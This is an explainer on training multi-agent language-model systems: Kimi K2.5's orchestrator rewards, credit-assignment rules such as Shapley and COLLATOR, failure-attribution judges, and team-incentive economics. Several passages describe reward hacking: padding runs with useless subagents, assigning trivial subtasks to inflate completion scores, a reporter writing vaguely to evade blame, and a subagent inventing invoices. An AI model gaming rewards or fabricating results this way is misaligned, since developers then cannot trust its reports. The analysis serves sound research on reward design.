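In the technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi Team describes training the model to split a task among several agents. The reward at first combines the whole-task grade with other rewards, and by the end it is the whole-task grade alone. Among published cases of products in use, this is the closest to decomposed agent work. Unlike in the sales report, where the cleaner passes its table to the calculator, the subagents mostly work in parallel on separate searches or documents. Moonshot also trains only the orchestrator.

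### How the orchestrator delegates

The orchestrator can search the web, open pages and run code. It also has two tools for delegation. One creates a subagent from a name and standing instructions, and the other sends a named subagent a written task. Several subagents can run at once, each with its own working memory, and each returns a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator doesn't receive the searches and reasoning behind that message.

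In one of Moonshot's examples, a user supplied 32 recordings of a video game, totaling about 40 gigabytes, and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator created 32 subagents, gave each one a recording and told it where to save its analysis. The first subagent extracted 82 frames, saved its analysis and replied with a summary. If a subagent misreads a recording, the mistake can end up on the web page unless the orchestrator catches it in the summary or the saved file.

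A swarm might produce the sales report by assigning one subagent to each of four regions and having the orchestrator merge their tables. If the northern subagent reports its sales in thousands of dollars without stating the unit, the orchestrator's only clue is that the number is implausibly small.

### Why Moonshot trains only the orchestrator

The subagents are copies of a model saved earlier in training, and their parameters stay fixed while the orchestrator learns. The training procedure treats their replies as outside information, like search results, and updates the orchestrator only on what it wrote itself.

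Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. The first is the credit problem, because a final answer can be correct despite a subagent's mistake, or wrong even when some subagents did their jobs well. The second is stability, because subagents that trained alongside the orchestrator would keep changing their behaviour while it learned to manage them. Freezing the subagents also let Moonshot save computing power by starting with small ones and moving to larger ones later.

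The orchestrator still has a credit problem, because Moonshot's algorithm gives everything it wrote in a run the same group-relative advantage. Nine good assignments and one bad one are therefore reinforced or discouraged equally. Subagent errors also add noise. If ten subagents must all succeed and each does so 95% of the time, a sound plan fails in about 40% of runs. This noise averages out over many groups of attempts, so it slows the orchestrator's learning more than it misdirects it.

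### Three terms, two of them temporary

The reward for a run is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, is the outcome reward for the whole task. A fixed rule grades tasks that have checkable answers. The formula includes r_perf in every run, so Kimi K2.5 is evidence about mixing rewards, not about random audits.

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents that run in parallel. Moonshot added it to prevent what it calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. Without this reward, an orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to delegate would probably score better by working alone, and training would then remove delegation before it could improve. But the orchestrator can also earn the reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and classes it as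 reward hacking.

The second term, r_finish, is the share of assigned subtasks that the subagents complete, and it is meant to discourage such padding. Subagents that aren't given a proper task tend not to complete one, which lowers the share. However, the orchestrator can also raise the share by assigning trivial subtasks or by keeping hard ones away from subagents that might fail. Moonshot doesn't explain how it decides that a subtask is complete. If a subagent only has to return an answer, a table in the wrong unit counts as complete, which makes r_finish a very weak partial check.

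Both auxiliary weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training. According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, the reward encourages parallelism early and gradually shifts the focus to task success. Moonshot has not published the starting weights or how fast they fall.

### Three runs, early and late in training

The example below uses invented weights of λ₁ = 0.3 and λ₂ = 0.2 early in training, and zero for both at the end. Suppose also that r_parallel rises from 0 with no subagents to 1 with ten or more, and that r_finish is 0 when there are no subtasks. The numbers in brackets are advantages if the three runs form one group. Moonshot's algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

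| Run | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Early reward | Late reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty trivial subtasks, all finished; wrong report | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 (−0.44) | 0 (−0.67) |
| One agent does everything; correct report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 (+0.06) | 1 (+0.33) |
| One subagent per region; correct report | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.32 (+0.38) | 1 (+0.33) |

Early in training, the reward reinforces the useful division of labour most strongly and discourages the padded run. But if the weights λ₁ and λ₂ added up to more than 1, the padded run would earn more reward than the single agent that got the report right.

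Even with modest weights, the ranking becomes unreliable when no run in the group succeeds. If the other two runs also produced wrong reports, the early rewards would be 0.50, 0 and 0.32, and the advantages would be +0.23, −0.27 and +0.05, so training would reinforce the padded run most. Groups like this are probably common at the start, when the orchestrator is weakest and the auxiliary weights are highest. Late in training, the same three runs would all score 0, so the model would learn nothing from them.

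So the speed at which the weights fall matters. If they fall too fast, the orchestrator may go back to working alone before delegation improves its results, but a slower decline gives it more time to get into the habit of padding. Developers have to choose a schedule instead of the permanent weight that a fixed blend of process and outcome rewards requires. The advantage is that once the weights reach zero, no subtask reward can conflict with the whole-task grade.

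Moonshot also trains for shorter responses, another secondary goal, under a condition that might help here. Its training alternates between phases with and without a length limit, and in the limited phases it enforces the limit only on problems the model already solves often enough. When Moonshot tried this on an earlier model, output shrank by 25% to 30% with little loss of performance. A similar condition on the auxiliary terms would stop them from reinforcing padding in groups where every run fails. It would also remove the bonus on the hardest tasks, where rewarding the orchestrator for delegating may matter most.

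*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains another orchestrator with a reward that adds four terms, for a correct answer, correct format, diversity and efficiency. The diversity term covers both parallel calls and varied combinations of tools. The formula does not reduce the weight of any term during training. The first three terms each range from 0 to 1, so before efficiency is counted, a wrong answer with full marks for format and diversity scores 2, the same as a correct answer in the right format reached without parallel calls or varied tools. This balance is risky if the developers mainly want correct answers.

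### A limit on critical steps

Once the auxiliary weights are zero, the single agent and the regional subagents earn the same reward. Moonshot still favours the faster run, because it limits each run by its critical steps rather than its total steps:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

At each stage t, the critical-step count adds the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, to the steps of the slowest subagent. Suppose each of four regions needs ten steps of invoice collection. A single agent takes 40 critical steps. Four parallel subagents take 11, because the orchestrator spends one step launching them and then waits ten. If one subagent handles three regions and another handles one, the count is 31. With a limit of 20, only the run with four subagents finishes in time to earn the outcome reward.

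Zhang's description of this metric as penalising pseudo-parallelism is only partly right. If the orchestrator adds 16 useless subagents that take five steps each, the total rises from 41 steps to 121, but the critical steps stay at 11. The metric doesn't reward useless subagents, but it penalises them only if they add a stage or run longer than the useful work. A developer who pays for every step would also want a limit on total steps.

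The training tasks also encourage delegation. Moonshot's prompts do not tell the model to work in parallel, but they call for many independent searches or long documents, work that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits. Moonshot's training curves show accuracy and parallelism rising together. The parallelism bonus may have started this rise, but the step limit and the choice of tasks could have sustained it, or even produced it on their own.

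### Results with and without the swarm

BrowseComp questions require facts that are hard to find on the web. WideSearch tasks require long lists of items, and the score combines the share of required items the agent found with the share of its listed items that are correct. Moonshot designed its in-house benchmark for tasks that benefit from parallel work, such as reading more than 100 documents.

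| Benchmark | K2.5 as a single agent | K2.5 with the swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| In-house benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent.

Coordination accounts for only part of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp. The single agent failed automatically whenever a task outgrew its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. When Moonshot let it discard its history at that point and continue, it scored 74.9%, which is 3.5 points below the swarm, with each setting run once. The swarm could also do far more work, because its orchestrator had 15 steps on BrowseComp and each subagent had up to 100, so ten subagents could make 1,000 tool calls in total. The 6.3-point gain on WideSearch is more reliable because it is an average over four runs, but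 the swarm could again use more steps.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward mix. They compare a swarm with a single agent, so they can't separate the benefit of having subagents from the benefit of training the orchestrator to use them. To measure the value of the temporary terms, Moonshot would have to train one orchestrator with the falling weights, another on r_perf alone and perhaps a third with constant weights, and test them all with the same subagents. Zhang notes that outsiders can't run this experiment because the public material isn't detailed enough to reproduce the training.

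In *SwarmBench* (2026), an outside benchmark, K2.5 ran more subagents at once than any other model tested, but its time saving was no better than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* concludes that speed depends more on how well the orchestrator arranges the work, for example by avoiding repetition and needless waiting, than on the number of subagents. This result is what one would expect from a model whose training encouraged parallelism and never penalized padding, though it doesn't show that K2.5 pads its runs.

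### Habits that frozen subagents keep

Suppose that in a fifth of its runs, a frozen subagent reports figures in thousands of dollars without stating the unit. The whole-task grade will be low in those runs, but training changes only the orchestrator's parameters, so the subagent will keep making the same mistake throughout training.

The orchestrator can learn to work around the habit. It writes the subagents' instructions, so it can tell them to give every amount in dollars, and training would reinforce that instruction if reports scored better with it. It can also send a second subagent to check the totals, or do that part of the job itself. The instruction would probably be enough to fix the unit problem, so freezing the subagents is a reasonable first choice when they are already competent and follow instructions.

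Some subagent habits are harder for the orchestrator to manage. A collector that invents invoices when a shop's system is down may keep doing so after the orchestrator tells it to stop, and the orchestrator can't tell from the collector's single message whether the invoices are real. Low grades might eventually teach the orchestrator to stop delegating that job, but the frozen collector won't learn to report the outage. Changing the collector requires training it on its share of the failure, which brings back the credit problem that Moonshot avoided.

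A workaround can also cause errors once the fault is fixed. Suppose the subagents always report figures in thousands of dollars, and the orchestrator learns to multiply them by 1,000. If the developers later switch to subagents that report in dollars, every total will be a thousand times too large. Moonshot switched from small to larger subagents during training, which may have discouraged such specific workarounds because they had to keep working after the switch. Developers who replace frozen subagents should repeat the whole-task grading even if the new ones do better on every subtask.

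### Moonshot's later models

Moonshot kept the design for K2.6. The help page Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* says that only the orchestrator is trained, comparing it to a coach and the subagents to players. It lists the same three parts of the reward. The maximum number of parallel subagents rose from 100 to 300, according to The Decoder.

It isn't clear whether Moonshot kept this design for Kimi K3. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), mentions an analysis with more than 20 subagents running at once but doesn't describe how Moonshot trained them or their orchestrator. genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes a different overall training method, in which Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then trained a single model to imitate them. The agentic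 specialists may have learned orchestration, with or without frozen subagents.

K3 also scored 90.4% on BrowseComp without discarding any history, using a context window of a million tokens, about four times as long as K2.5's. Moonshot lists no separate swarm score. K3 is a much larger model, so its score can't be credited to the longer window alone, but the result fits the earlier sign that much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp came from getting around a context limit.

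## Passing a whole-task failure back to the components

Moonshot avoided the credit problem by training only the orchestrator, but developers who train all four components of the sales report have to solve it. When an audit finds that the northern total is wrong by a factor of a thousand, they must turn that single result into a separate reward for each component.

### Four credit rules for one wrong report

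The whole-task grade O is 0 for this report and 1 for a correct one, so there is one point of loss to distribute among the components. Assume for now that the developers can replace any component with a better version and that the others then repeat their earlier choices. Replacing the cleaner with one that writes dollars would fix the report, and so would replacing the calculator with one that reads the column header. Replacing the collector or the reporter would not change the grade.

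| Credit rule | Collector | Cleaner | Calculator | Reporter | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for all | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Penalty for the part judged at fault (here the calculator) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in outcome when one part is replaced | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley average | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 15 |

Under the first rule, each of N components receives (O − 1)/N. Zhang calls this spreading of credit over uninvolved components credit diffusion.

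Under the second rule, a person or model reads the run and names the component at fault, which gets −1 while the rest get 0. This requires no reruns. In this case, though, the judge could correctly name either the cleaner or the calculator. If the judge names the calculator, the cleaner keeps writing figures in thousands, which does no harm until the developers install a different calculator.

The third rule compares the grade with the grade after a replacement:

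Dᵢ = O − O(with i replaced)

Replacing one component at a time clears the collector and the reporter, but it assigns two points of penalty for one point of loss. It can also assign no penalty for a failure. If the cleaner drops a shop and the calculator misreads the unit, replacing either one alone leaves the report wrong, so every component gets 0.

The Shapley average covers both cases. Let v(S) be the grade once the developers have replaced every component in the set S. Component i's share of the blame is

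φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The table shows this share as a penalty, with a minus sign. An equivalent procedure is to replace the components one by one in random order and charge the one whose replacement fixes the report. For the unit mismatch that is whichever of the cleaner and the calculator comes first, so each pays half. When both need replacing it is whichever comes second, and again each pays half. The price is 2ᴺ − 1 reruns, which is 15 for four components and 1,023 for ten. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this rule to Lloyd Shapley's work of 1953, and describes an ancestor of the third rule in COMA, a 2018 method for training several agents together.

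Even the Shapley average fails when the two repairs are incompatible. Suppose the new calculator assumes that every table is in thousands. It works with the old cleaner, and the new cleaner works with the old calculator, but the two new components together produce a total a thousand times too large. Replacing both then gains nothing, and both Shapley shares are 0. The third rule would penalise both components and might lead them to adopt these incompatible repairs. Training one component at a time would avoid this.

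### What happens downstream of a replacement

The zeros in the table hold only if the other components repeat their choices. If they don't, a single rerun can penalize an early component for a chance failure in a later one. In the running example, the cleaner writes thousands in only a fifth of runs. If the developers replace the collector, the cleaner has to run again, and four times out of five it will write dollars. If each of the three later components also has a 5% chance of an ordinary failure, the rerun is correct 0.8 × 0.95³, or about 69%, of the time. The collector therefore loses 0.69 on average, even though it did not cause the original failure. The reporter loses nothing, because no other component runs after it.

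Rerunning each decision several times reduces this problem. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains an orchestrator by returning to one of its decisions, drawing alternatives, and rerunning everything that follows each one. In the collector's case, every alternative would succeed about 69% of the time, so none would stand out. The performance reward is the probability, under a uniform prior, that a decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in the same number of attempts. One success in one attempt earns 0.83, two in four earn 0.92, four in four earn 0.996, and no successes earn 0.5. With frozen executors, the trained orchestrator beat the strongest baselines by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks.

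A developer can also delete a component instead of replacing it. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, in which one 8-billion-parameter model plays both a planner and its workers. SHARP masks one worker's contribution, leaves the others' in place, and credits that worker with the change in correctness. The paper presents this as an approximation of the Shapley value, which averages many such comparisons for each worker. SHARP computes only one per worker, so ten workers need ten comparisons instead of 1,023.

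SHARP averaged 32.6 over four search and question-answering benchmarks, while the best rival, which gave every agent the same outcome reward, averaged 30.8. On one benchmark, crediting only the planner raised accuracy from 47.0% to 47.6%, crediting only the workers raised it to 48.0%, and crediting both raised it to 50.8%. After training, 13% of subagents had positive credit, 4% had negative credit, and deleting any one of the other 83% made no difference. Some of those were probably useless, but two workers who find the same essential fact would also get zero credit each. Assigning credit by deletion works much better for parallel searches like these than for the sales report, where removing the cleaner from a failed run would be unlikely to produce a correct report.

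### COLLATOR: changing one field of a plan

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, apply the replacement rule to an orchestrator's plan. For each question, a 7-billion-parameter model writes a plan that lists the agents. Each entry gives an agent's duty, the size of the model that will play it (7, 14 or 32 billion parameters), and the earlier agents whose output it reads. Frozen worker models then carry out the plan. The reward for a valid plan is

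R = task success + 1.5 · B − 0.1 · Ω

B runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the workers use fewer tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Ω grows with the number of agents, the number of connections and the depth of the plan. An invalid plan gets a negative reward.

Training starts with 500 example plans from a larger model and continues with GRPO, using four plans per question. GRPO gives every word of a plan the same advantage. To find out which part mattered, the trainer makes one change to a valid plan:

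- it deletes one connection between agents,
- it replaces a specific duty with a generic one, or
- it moves one agent to the next smaller model.

It then reruns the edited plan and computes ΔR, the original reward minus the new one. An extra term in the loss makes the better version of that field more likely:

−w · log σ( 0.1 · sign(ΔR) · [s(original) − s(edited)] )

Here, s is the average log-probability of the words in the edited field, σ is the logistic function, and w is |ΔR| divided by 0.5 and capped at 1. Suppose a plan earns 2.0 and the same plan with a smaller calculator model earns 2.3. Then ΔR is −0.3, so the trainer favours the smaller model with w = 0.6. The extra term has a weight of 0.05 in the total loss, and the trainer ignores differences below 0.01.

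On six benchmarks of school mathematics, general knowledge and short programs, COLLATOR averaged 90.7%, compared with 88.5% for the next best method, a fixed tree of agents. The ablations isolate the effect of the credit rule better than this comparison does. Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the average number of worker tokens per question, weighted by model size.

| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | AQuA |
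|---|---|---|---|
| Example plans only | 72.9%; 1,951 | 81.7%; 1,564 | 79.5%; 1,422 |
| With GRPO | 83.1%; 2,543 | 93.4%; 3,743 | 85.4%; 3,013 |
| With GRPO and one-field edits, weight 0.05 | 84.3%; 2,148 | 94.3%; 3,362 | 86.2%; 2,056 |
| With GRPO and one-field edits, weight 0.10 | 78.4%; 2,643 | 87.3%; 3,421 | 77.6%; 2,491 |

The edits added about one point of accuracy, or two more right answers on AQuA's 254 questions. Token savings were larger, at 10% to 32%. This reward would be expected to favor token savings, because token use can contribute more to it than a right answer does, and many edits change how many tokens a plan uses without changing its answer. Leaving out any one kind of edit lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and leaving out the deletion of connections lowered it the most.

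In the last row, doubling the weight made the orchestrator six to nine points less accurate than the one at 0.05, and clearly worse than one with no edits. Each comparison uses one run of each plan, so some of the differences are luck. A heavier weight magnifies luck along with everything else, which may have caused the drop, but this is a guess.

To limit the tokens used by reruns, the trainer stores every worker's output and repeats only the calls whose inputs change. With these reruns, total token use in training rose by 21.6%, from 7.33 to 8.90 million. The finished orchestrator used about 11% fewer tokens per task than the one trained by GRPO alone, enough to offset the extra training tokens after roughly 11,000 tasks.

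Like decomposed agent work, COLLATOR has a plan, several agents and handovers between them. But its tasks are short, a program grades every run, and the agents themselves never learn. All three edits also remove something, so they can show that an existing instruction matters but can't add a missing one. For example, if the orchestrator happens to tell the cleaner to write dollars, replacing that duty with a generic one will spoil some reports, and training will reinforce the instruction.

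### How often a judge finds the right component

Reading a failed run takes much less work than rerunning it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can find the cause of a failure this way. Its benchmark, Who&When, has 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The model has to find the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling these errors and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

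The best method in 2025 identified the agent responsible for a failure in 53.5% of cases and the responsible step in 14.2%. By late 2026 the models were much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave failed runs to several current models, and *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) introduced a method that inspects handovers. Records in the benchmark average about nine steps for the automatically generated teams and 29 for the hand-built team.

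| Judge | Generated teams: agent | Generated teams: step | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole record at once (2025) | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| BLADE | 67% | 54% | 59% | 31% |

The percentages for the two Claude models imply test sets of 63 and 28 runs, so the difference between 36% and 39% is a single run. Results in other papers vary widely. *ReCast* (2026) reports 84% step accuracy on one benchmark and 27% to 36% on another. *ASCon* (2026) reports 82% for agents and 64% for steps on its main benchmark.

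Planted errors are probably part of the reason for high scores. BLADE found the right step in 81% of runs of Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent team, when researchers had planted the error. The hand-built team in Who&When is also Magentic-One, but its errors arose naturally, and BLADE found the right step in 31% of those runs. A judge tested on planted errors will probably do worse on real ones.

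BLADE fits the unit mismatch most closely because it examines how one agent uses another's output. It first estimates which earlier steps each decision relied on. For up to two of these steps per decision, a model then chooses among nine labels for the handover, including faithful use, misinterpretation, and passing on an existing error. A final judgement uses these findings but can overrule them. Adding the handover findings raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 points over a version that only traced which steps depended on which. Judging all 1,228 runs cost about $1.90.

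For the sales report, BLADE would presumably label the calculator's use of 4,200 as a misinterpretation and attribute the failure to the calculator. The earliest-error rule would attribute it to the cleaner, if the annotators count an unexpected but clearly labelled unit as a mistake. Either label is defensible, so a judge that picks one will sometimes be marked wrong. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in a newer version of the benchmark have several acceptable answers.

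An agent that detects a problem during the run can supply better evidence. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a subagent can pause and ask the orchestrator to change its instructions or tools. A model then decides whether the orchestrator's earlier decision caused the problem. An ambiguous instruction counts against the orchestrator, but a change the user makes to the task midway does not. This method would miss the unit mismatch, because neither the cleaner nor the calculator detects anything wrong.

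### What misplaced blame does to training

A judge's errors affect the deterrence condition in the same way as an audit's. The average penalty for the habit is proportional to a − f, where a is the chance that the judge blames the cleaner when its table in thousands spoils a report, and f is the chance that the cleaner gets a penalty despite producing a good table in dollars.

Suppose the judge is right two thirds of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other components. About 14% of good tables end up in a wrong report because of another component's mistake, so f is 0.14 × 0.33 / 3, or less than 2%, and a − f is 0.65. If the developers instead skip the judge and subtract the full F from every component after each failure, the cleaner is always penalized for its thousands and is also penalized for 14% of its good tables, so a − f is 0.86. This discourages the habit more strongly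 than using the judge does. Splitting F equally among the four components reduces the net penalty on the habit from 0.86F to 0.21F.

Using a judge reduces noise in training. With the shared penalty, the collector and the reporter lose reward over a mismatch they can't influence. This doesn't change their average update, because the penalty is equally likely whatever they do, but it makes individual updates more erratic. A judge that errs at random also mostly adds noise.

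A judge with consistent errors is more dangerous. Suppose it tends to blame the reporter whenever a wrong figure appears in a confident sentence. The reporter can then exploit the judge, as it could any other partial check, by writing vaguely to avoid blame. Training will reinforce the vagueness and leave the unit problem unfixed.

The closest experimental evidence on credit rules comes from *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Four or eight copies of a 4-billion-parameter model searched a shared set of documents for contradictory pairs and submitted one combined list. The group was scored on F1, which balances precision (the share of listed pairs that are real) against recall (the share of real pairs found). Training lasted 40 steps.

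| Credit rule | F1, four agents | Precision, four agents | F1, eight agents | Precision, eight agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5% | 33.3% | 19.5% | 33.9% |
| Own success | 7.7% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Same team reward for all | 10.9% | 15.3% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Shapley credit | 15.9% | 58.4% | 20.1% | 49.7% |

Rewarding each agent for its own success made the group worse on everything in the table, because agents listed more doubtful pairs and the errors counted against the group. The team reward hardly raised F1 with four agents and lowered it with eight, although it rewarded F1 directly. Shapley credit penalizes an agent for the false pairs it lists. He and colleagues' rule also kept a quarter of the weight on the team score and passed half of each agent's positive share to the agents whose messages it had cited, so the Shapley formula may not account for all of the improvement.

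Calculating Shapley credit required no reruns here because the group's output is a merged list, so a program can remove one agent's entries and score the rest again. The sales report can't be rescored this way, because if the cleaner produced a different table, the calculator and the reporter would have to redo their work.

### Holmström's teams and Rasmusen's lotteries

Bengt Holmström studied the same problem in partnerships in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). The partners divide what they jointly produce, and nobody can observe how much effort each one makes. Each partner bears the full burden of his own effort but receives only part of what it adds. Holmström proved that if the shares always add up to the whole product, no way of dividing it makes efficient effort an equilibrium. For the same reason, no audit rate could deter the separately trained cleaner once four components split the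 penalty.

Holmström's solution is to penalize the whole group. If the product falls short, everyone loses money and an outsider keeps it, because partners on their own would be tempted to share it out after all. Developers don't need an outsider, because reward isn't money and nobody has to receive what a component loses. They can subtract 2 from each of the four components, a total of 8 for one failure, which leaves the cleaner in the same position as if it bore the penalty alone. Holmström's impossibility result therefore doesn't apply to trained components, though his explanation of why split penalties are weak does.

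Eric Rasmusen's *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (1987) describes schemes that keep the money inside the team. After a bad result, one scheme fines a single member chosen at random and divides the fine among the others. Another fines everyone except one random member, who collects the fines. If every member is equally likely to be chosen, each member's average transfer is zero, so the schemes deter only people who dislike risk.

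A component in training isn't averse to risk. The simplest update is proportional to the advantage, so transfers that average zero have no effect on the average update, and Rasmusen's schemes fail. The developers could drop the transfers and keep the lottery, but random blame has no advantage here over shared blame. To reduce each component's reward by 2 on average, they would subtract 8 from one random component or about 2.67 from all but one. The standard deviations of these penalties are 3.5 and 1.2, compared with zero if they subtract 2 from every component. Dividing by the group's standard deviation dampens large penalties, which is the opposite of what risk aversion does.

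### One whole-task grade for four components

Audits at p = 0.1 cost $128,000 over the training run priced earlier. Each step of 512 attempts yields about 51 grades, and about eight of those reveal a previously undetected failure. All four components have to learn from the same eight failures. Only 12% of groups of eight attempts include one of these failures. If the developers also blamed one component at random for each failure, a given component would receive a penalty in about one attempt in 250.

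With inverse-probability weighting, a caught failure counts as −10. The earlier variance formula gives this signal a standard deviation of 1.26, compared with 0.37 under a full audit. A shared penalty sends the same noisy signal to every component, including those whose behaviour is irrelevant. The components should at least have separate baselines. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a finding that using a common baseline for agents with different reward patterns makes their gradients unstable.

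Reruns remove the noise from other components' failures, but not the noise from auditing only one run in ten. Audits would catch about 4,150 failures over the training run. Rerunning each failure four times, at five dollars per rerun, would cost $83,000, and the 15 reruns per failure needed for a Shapley average would cost $311,000. Storing the outputs of unchanged components would lower both costs.

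The same $83,000 would raise the audit rate from 10% to about 16.5%. To compare the two, let s be the share of caught failures that involve a given component, h the undetected failure rate, and m the number of reruns per failure. Reruns cut the variance of that component's signal to roughly s times its old value. They also multiply the bill by 1 + mh, and spending that money on audits would cut the variance by about that factor. Reruns are therefore the better purchase for a component when

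s < 1 / (1 + mh)

With h = 0.16, the threshold is about 61% for four reruns and 29% for the 15 that the Shapley average needs. If four unrelated faults each cause a quarter of the failures, both kinds of rerun are worthwhile, though the Shapley average only barely is. With ten components, the Shapley average's threshold falls below 1%. If the unit mismatch is the only fault, s is 1 for the cleaner and the calculator, so more audits would help them more than reruns would, and reruns would only reduce some noise for the collector and the reporter. Reruns are somewhat less attractive than this calculation suggests, because it treats each one as conclusive and ignores the downstream luck described above.

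Developers don't have to rerun every failure, though. On the hand-built team in Who&When, all three judging methods of 2025 correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs. At BLADE's price, judging all 4,150 caught failures would cost less than ten dollars. Four reruns on each of 60 failures would cost another $1,200 and show whether the judge blamed the right components. If most of those failures disappear with a new cleaner or a new calculator, the developers can add a test that passes the cleaner's table to the calculator. The test can then detect the mismatch in every run, instead of only in the one run out of ten that was audited.
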